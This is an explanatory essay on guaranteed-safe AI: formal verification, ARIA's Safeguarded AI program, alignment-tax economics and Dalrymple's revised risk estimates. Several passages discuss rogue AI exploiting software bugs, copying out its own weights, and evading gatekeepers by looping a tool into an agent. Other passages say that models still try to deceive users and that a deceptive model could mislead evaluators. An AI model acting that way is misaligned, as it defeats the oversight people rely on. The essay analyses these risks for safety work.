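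The training method also affects a model's other skills. When Huan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, the copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 and its programming score from 29.7 to 21.9. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitation does, though it reports only limited gains outside mathematics. But developers can't rely on imitation to keep a prover narrow, because the science score of Huan's imitation-trained copy rose from 42.6 to 55.9.

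Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. If the AI trains on one problem *x*, its chance of using strategy *z* on a new problem *x*′ becomes proportional to:

P₀(*z* | *x*′) × (P₁(*z* | *x*) / P₀(*z* | *x*))ᶜ

P₀ is the probability before training and P₁ is the probability after it. The exponent *c* measures how much the AI's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap.

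An AI might work through every case on 20% of its attempts and go with its first idea on the other 80%, both in mathematics and in planning a laboratory experiment. Suppose training then raises the careful strategy to 80% on the mathematics problem. If *c* is 0.5, the weights for the laboratory problem become 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 for the careful strategy and 0.8 × √¼ = 0.4 for the other. The AI now works carefully on half of its laboratory plans instead of a fifth, without having trained on any. If *c* is 0, its laboratory planning doesn't change. If a new problem calls for a different strategy, the same shift makes the AI worse at it, which could explain the falling scores.

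These experiments don't show what would happen with a prover trained only on mathematics and computer science. Qwen and Gemma had already been trained on general text, so the later training may have helped them use knowledge they already had. A prover with no knowledge of biology couldn't answer biology questions, however well it reasoned. But it might need only the facts, which someone could supply by asking it to formalize a biology textbook or by connecting it to the internet.

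The models were also small, and most of the gains were modest, so this is weak evidence for a sharp left turn. It is better evidence against relying on a narrow training set to keep a model safe, since developers couldn't predict from the training data which other skills would improve.

### Helicopters that hackers could not take over

Restricting output to verified software has a stronger record. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that can carry a crew. The verified components included the seL4 microkernel. According to Ammann, expert red teams tried to break the software and failed.

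These attacks complemented the proofs, because the red teams could look for mistakes in the specifications and hardware assumptions on which the proofs depended. But the attackers were people working before AI became good at finding bugs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. This means that verified systems will face much more persistent attackers, although it doesn't show that AI could have broken the HACMS software, because Firefox isn't formally verified.

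In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million to find out whether AI could make this kind of software practical on a large scale. It planned to fund three to six blue teams to build and verify software, and one independent red team to attack it. Each eight-week cycle would have six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for review. The red team could watch the blue teams' work throughout, and all specifications and proofs would be public. Possible targets include operating systems, proof checkers and the software that runs AI models.

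The projects were due to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027. ARIA now accepts applications from blue teams on a rolling basis. On its funding page, ARIA says it will announce the successful teams in the coming months and reports no results yet.

One suggested target for such a proof is WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between devices that many organizations use to control access to their networks. A blue team would verify the software that decides which devices may connect. The proof would show that only authorized devices can reach a given resource, even when keys change or someone loses access. But it would assume that the organization issues identities correctly. If an attacker persuades an employee to issue one, the software will meet its specification and still let the attacker in.

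ARIA therefore limits its claims to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that work only by sending bits through wires. It argues that defenders can describe every route such an attack could take and prove that the software behaves correctly on all of them, leaving no flaws to exploit. It cites estimates that these attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve deceiving people or tampering with suppliers, and would remain even if the software were perfect.

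### Beneath the verified code

A proof about source code also doesn't cover what the compiler and processor do with that code. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and can introduce bugs. Researchers have addressed this problem for C with CompCert, a verified compiler that took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. CompCert still relies on a description of the processor, and ARIA notes that manufacturers usually publish these descriptions as hundreds of pages of prose that contains ambiguities.

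Even a simple program can behave unexpectedly on real hardware. Suppose two processor cores share two numbers, *x* and *y*, that both start at 0. One core sets *x* to 1 and then reads *y*. The other sets *y* to 1 and then reads *x*. If the cores take turns, whichever writes second must read a 1, because the other has already written. But on many processors both can read 0, because each core may briefly hold its own write in a private buffer. A program might use this exchange to make sure that only one core at a time changes a bank balance. A proof that the program works could be valid under the assumption that the cores take turns, but on these processors both cores could still change the balance at once and lose money.

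A proof about a program's outputs can also miss what its timing reveals. For example, a program might check an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stop at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, so it meets its specification. An attacker guessing blindly might need 26⁸, or about 209 billion, attempts. But an attacker who can time each check can find the letters one by one in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts, because the check takes slightly longer when another letter is right. Programmers can make the check always compare all eight letters, but they still depend on the processor taking the same time for every letter.

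Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs down to the physics of the chips, starting with simple sensors and memory devices. ARIA also wants its teams to work down towards the hardware, but acknowledges that this isn't practical with existing tools. Until it is, confining an AI to verified code gives a guarantee only about an idealized computer. An AI that understands real processors better than the people who wrote the proof's assumptions might find where those assumptions are wrong.

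### Is secure software an AI safety plan?

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic welcomed the prospect of more secure software but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one. The objection is that an AI can be dangerous without exploiting a bug. For example, a company might give an AI valid passwords and broad authority, and the AI could misuse them on systems that all work as specified.

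Ammann argues in the same post that verified infrastructure would limit the damage from rogue AI systems as well as human attackers. An AI often has to break into computers before it can shut down a power grid or copy itself elsewhere, and it has fewer ways to break in if their software has no exploitable bugs. This protection doesn't depend on the AI's values, and it works even against systems whose developers never agreed to use a gatekeeper.

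Another commenter defended the link to AI safety by pointing to the theft of model weights. A company might build a well-aligned AI powerful enough to help slow the worldwide race toward superintelligence, but the plan could fail if someone stole a copy and used it for other purposes. The commenter thought the leading companies were nowhere near able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. Verified software could help prevent theft, and the same barriers would make it harder for an AI to send out its own weights, but they wouldn't stop an employee with legitimate access from taking them.

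ARIA's change of direction fits both views. The program originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In its current plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. The proofs would mostly protect what an AI might attack, instead of checking everything the AI does. This is useful safety work, but it gives up the original promise of keeping dangerous AI behind a gatekeeper.

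Keeping that promise would mean using such an AI only where people can verify its answers. A commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work this would allow if each answer also had to be proven unique. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. The uniqueness requirement would exclude most programming, because many different programs can meet the same specification, so the fraction would be larger without it. Ammann argues in the post that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work.

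The size of the fraction matters a great deal. If AI could instantly do a share *v* of all work with verified results, and people did the rest at their usual pace, they could get through it faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *v*)

When *v* is 30%, this is about 1.4, and when *v* is 90%, it is 10. For software that people can specify exactly, *v* may be close to 90%, but deciding what the software should do is still work that no checker can do. The smaller *v* is across the whole economy, the more people would give up by keeping powerful AI confined, and the stronger the commercial pressure to let it out.

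## Can guaranteed-safe systems compete with unconstrained ones?

A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems it constrains. If nine out of ten developers use gatekeepers, the tenth can still release a system that pursues whatever goals it learned in training. Adam Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that people are only as safe as the least safe model, so researchers need safety techniques that give their users a competitive advantage.

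Most safety techniques add expense and reduce performance, which researchers call the alignment tax. Users of a guaranteed-safe system have to pay for the world model and specification, wait for each check, and give up safe actions that the verifier can't prove safe.

### What a guarantee costs

Most of a world model's cost is upfront. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected building the model for the Open Agency Architecture to be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reader of their post asked whether that estimate included formally verifying every computer an AI might attack. A model of a single power grid would cost far less.

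The effect of verification delay depends on the task. An AI agent that takes 200 actions of ten seconds each finishes in about 33 minutes. If every action must also wait 30 seconds for a verifier, the job takes two hours and 13 minutes. Engineers can avoid most of this delay when they can prove a whole range of actions safe in advance, but not when each action is new.

The largest cost can come from rejecting safe actions. In the toy power grid, a sound model that always assumes the line's hot-weather limit of 95 megawatts makes the verifier reject a setting of 100 even on cool days, when 100 would be safe. If the distant plant's power is £40 per megawatt-hour cheaper, losing those 5 megawatts costs the town £200 an hour, or up to about £1.75 million a year. A model that included the temperature would save most of that money, but someone would have to write and audit it.

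We can compare these costs with the benefit. Suppose each of an AI's plans saves a grid operator *v* pounds compared with the way the grid runs today. A gatekeeper refuses a share *r* of those plans, each check costs *d*, and the world model costs *F* to build and lasts for *N* plans. If the gatekeeper prevents every accident, it is worth having when:

*rv* + *d* + *F*/*N* < *h*

Here *h* is the operator's expected accident cost per plan without the gatekeeper. If *v* is £1,000, *r* is 10%, *d* is £5, and a £20 million model lasts for a million plans, the left side is £100 + £5 + £20 = £125. If each accident costs the operator £10 million and the unconstrained AI causes one accident per 50,000 plans, *h* is £200 and the gatekeeper pays for itself. At one accident per 100,000 plans, *h* falls to £100 and the operator saves money by doing without the gatekeeper.

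### Reusing the model

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the costs fall over time because developers can reuse the world model and specification for each new AI. This would give them less reason to evade safety measures. If the grid's model is used for ten million plans instead of one million, its cost per plan falls from £20 to £2.

However, reuse lowers the total only from £125 to £107, because it doesn't make the checks faster or the refusals rarer. Reuse also works best when a new AI does the same job better. If the operators let a later AI control the switches that connect each neighborhood, they have to extend the model and write new rules about blackouts.

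Reuse also puts whoever pays first at a disadvantage, because competitors can benefit from the shared model without paying. This is a good reason for public funding. According to Ammann, the tools ARIA funds are open source or permissively licensed by default.

### Agreeing to wait

A developer that guarantees its AI is safe can fall behind rivals that do no safety work, even if the guarantee takes little effort. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA therefore aimed to make possible an agreement that developers would use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems had made the world safe enough from rogue AI. Dalrymple estimated that developers might agree to this if it took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in that time. Keeping the agreement would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer would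 gain by breaking it alone.

A much simpler game than Dalrymple's shows why both numbers matter. Two developers each look 50 years ahead, and unconstrained AI is worth one unit a year to each of them. If either races ahead, there is a 45% chance of an immediate catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so a developer that races can expect 0.55 × 50 = 27.5 units. If both wait 15 years and get 0.05 units a year in the meantime, each ends up with 0.05 × 15 + 35 = 35.75 units, so neither has a reason to race. If they had to wait 30 years, each would get only 21.5 units and could expect more from racing.

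Even with the shorter wait, the agreement is fragile because each developer will wait only if it is confident that the other will. If one races anyway, the other can't prevent the catastrophe by waiting. It would expect 0.55 × 35.75 ≈ 19.7 units from waiting and 27.5 from racing, so it would race too.

Ammann argues that proofs can provide some of this confidence, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. For example, a developer might prove that a data center used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let the developer keep its commercial secrets. Test results are harder for a rival to trust unless the developer shares a lot of sensitive information. But a proof about one data center doesn't show that the developer has no others, so the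 parties would still need inspections.

A commenter in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a 2024 online discussion of the plan, called the 5% target a "95% safety tax". The commenter doubted that it would tempt developers enough and thought it would probably need worldwide enforcement. The 5% is a minimum that applies only during the wait, but reaching it could still be hard. ARIA now looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If unconstrained AI were worth £1 trillion a year, reaching 5% would take 100 applications worth £500 million each.

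### A pause close to AGI

Kolly and Segerie also consider the alignment tax high. They write that carrying out the Open Agency Architecture would require the major AI labs to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulations needed a lot of computing power. The labs would also have to be very close to AGI when they stopped, because the plan relies on near-AGI language models to write the world model. The plan could fail quickly if AGI came sooner than expected or the labs could not all agree.

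Using guaranteed-safe AI to end the period of acute risk would require both a worldwide pause and an AI close to AGI, and these conditions work against each other. As AI gets closer to AGI, it can write the world model better, but developers also gain more by breaking the agreement to pause. Kolly and Segerie suspect that an AI able to formalize enough of science for such a model could also do publishable machine learning research, and so begin to improve itself. Their objection does not apply to a gatekeeper for one power grid, which needs neither a worldwide pause nor an AI close to AGI.

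In a later review of the plan, Segerie was most concerned about the complete lack of prototypes. One idea had been a version of the video game Super Mario with an infra-Bayesian world model. Segerie argued that if this was as simple as it sounded, someone should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, a failed attempt would have been informative. The lack of prototypes was Segerie's main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers.

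Engineers have since tested many shields and certificates in simulation, which partly answers the complaint. But a buyer choosing between two AI systems also needs to know how much useful work each does, and few of those tests compare a certified system with the best uncertified one.

### A loop around a tool

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the market would choose such systems. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes using AI to write verified software but denies that this could replace work on the safety of general AI. He doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Companies would therefore still use neural networks for some work, and someone would have to deal with the risks.

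He also considers "tool AI" unstable. A tool AI answers questions or solves problems but takes no actions of its own. A user can ask it for the commands a robot should follow next, send them to the robot, and ask again. A few lines of code can repeat this forever, which turns the tool into an agent.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning. The AI can use any method of computation, provided it accepts only formally specified problems and returns each solution with a proof. He claims that such an AI could solve any problem people want solved just as well as one free to pursue its own goals.

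The reply answers the first objection for problems that people can specify. A verifier can check a plan for a power grid whether or not a neural network produced it. But a company can't formally specify a persuasive advertisement or a tactful letter to a customer, so it will use an unconstrained system for these. AI companies now sell agents for a wide range of office work, which fits Hatfield-Dodds's prediction about what the market would want.

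Whether the loop is dangerous depends on where the gatekeeper is. If every command has to pass through a gatekeeper, repeating the question doesn't get an unsafe command to the robot, as long as the specification covers the combined effect of many small actions. If the user has a copy of the tool without a gatekeeper, the proofs offer no protection.

Omohundro accepts that such copies are a serious problem. Governments could regulate powerful AI fairly easily if it needed trillion-dollar data centers, but he sees the mathematical ability of small models as a sign that a model on a phone might be able to cause harm. He therefore wants infrastructure that no AI can subvert, such as DNA synthesizers that make only permitted sequences. This would shift much of the alignment tax from AI developers to the owners of equipment that an AI might misuse.

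### ARIA's £59 million program

The main attempt to test these claims has been ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program. In its first call for proposals, in 2024, ARIA promised safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It aimed to build a gatekeeper for the most capable AI models.

Dalrymple designed the program's machine-learning strand to challenge the claim that provably safe AI could not compete economically. Its researchers would train a controller for a complex simulated system, prove bounds on its risk, and show that it outperformed uncertified controllers and coped better with adverse events. The applications strand would get an organization to run a system in production, to challenge the claim that nobody would use such AI.

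Neither strand got that far. ARIA planned to give a non-profit £18 million for the machine-learning work, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It published the call for the main award in June 2025 and canceled the strand that November, shortly before applications closed.

In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected. Ordinary commercial development would probably soon produce the abilities the £18 million was supposed to buy, and Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. The money went to the program's software tools instead.

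ARIA later dropped the second phase of its applications to physical systems as well. That strand was supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA wrote had been falsified by rapid progress. People who can already use a powerful model without a gatekeeper need some other reason to choose one that has one.

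In 2026 Ammann took over as the program's director, and Dalrymple became its technical advisor. A later version of the original plan had proposed international cooperation, which ARIA thought might involve joint working groups and shared funding. In May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program, which ends in late 2027, has turned to cybersecurity instead.

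ARIA stopped before anyone had compared guaranteed-safe AI with unconstrained AI, so this history doesn't show that guaranteed-safe AI loses. The progress that led ARIA to cancel the machine-learning strand also makes proofs easier to produce. But the original plan allowed up to 15 years for a transition to safe AI, and two of its main assumptions about the AI industry held for only about two years.

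### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple has also become much less worried about the AI that such systems would constrain. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that in January Dalrymple lowered an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

Dalrymple explained this view in early 2026 in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, an interview with a writer who goes by Vals. Dalrymple said current models are flawed but probably "in the right basin", meaning that they would become good if they kept reflecting on themselves and improving. The main reason is that language models learn from human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals, so they start with a fairly good idea of what it means to be good or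 wise, unlike AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch. Dalrymple still called a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple said that alignment had turned out to be "much much easier" than expected, but conceded that models still often try to deceive their users. Alfour replied that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and that neither people nor AI has yet discovered a concept of goodness that works outside familiar situations.

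Dalrymple's renewed confidence came largely from talking to language models, and Dalrymple thinks existing benchmarks don't measure the relevant quality well. These conversations are weak evidence for such a large change of view, because other people can't easily check them and a deceptive model could make the same good impression. Alfour warned that long conversations with a model also shape the evaluator's judgment. Several researchers Transformer quoted were more cautious about future systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

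In the interview with Vals, Dalrymple described a new role for formal verification, which is to help remove the remaining errors and deceptions from the work of mostly aligned AI systems. Those systems could also replace critical software with formally verified versions before hostile AI attacks it. Dalrymple said that a pause would have been better in 2023, but that open-source models already have nearly dangerous abilities, so the world needs aligned superintelligence as soon as possible to defend itself. Dalrymple no longer sees much hope in international governance, partly because China's progress in chipmaking and the spread of open-weight models make proliferation look unavoidable.

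A lower estimate of the danger also weakens the case for accepting a high alignment tax. If the chance of catastrophe in the two-developer game is 8% instead of 45%, a developer that races can expect 46 units, more than the 35.75 it gets by waiting 15 years. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about four years. But the game includes only the developers' own gains, and someone who also cares about everyone else's survival would accept a longer wait.

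### Who would pay for a guarantee?

Grid operators are already reluctant to use learning systems without safety guarantees, so a guaranteed-safe grid controller competes with today's methods rather than with unconstrained AI. In his 2024 plan, Dalrymple expected demand for guaranteed-safe systems in fields where reliability is essential, but not in entertainment, advertising or sales.

Certification could extend this demand to other fields. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that AI in safety-critical uses should meet standards as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to show that those systems were safe. An airline can't save money by buying an uncertified aircraft, and a similar rule for AI would stop developers from undercutting rivals who pay for a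 guarantee. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to meet the standards people apply to other dangers.

A regulator would still have to judge the world model and the specification, and confirm that the proof describes the actual system. Certification also works less well for AI than for aircraft because people can copy software and run it in a country that doesn't require a certificate.

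Liability would raise *h*, the accident cost that an operator expects to pay per plan. Suppose a blackout costs the grid operator £10 million and its customers £30 million, and the unconstrained AI causes one blackout in every 100,000 plans. The operator's own expected cost is £100 per plan, which is less than the £125 cost of the gatekeeper. If the operator also had to compensate its customers, *h* would rise to £400 and the operator would buy the gatekeeper.

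Liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is £1 billion a year, but a company worth £10 billion can expect to pay at most £10 million of it. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers have limited funds too, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction.

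Limits on capability would create demand for gatekeepers before any harm occurred. Suppose AI labs agreed to limit their systems' capabilities and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If they accepted a proven bound on risk as adequate, a gatekeeper would let a developer use more capable AI than the limit would otherwise allow.

Such an agreement would need a reliable way to measure capability. The labs would also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. If passing a set of tests were enough, they would have little reason to produce a proof.
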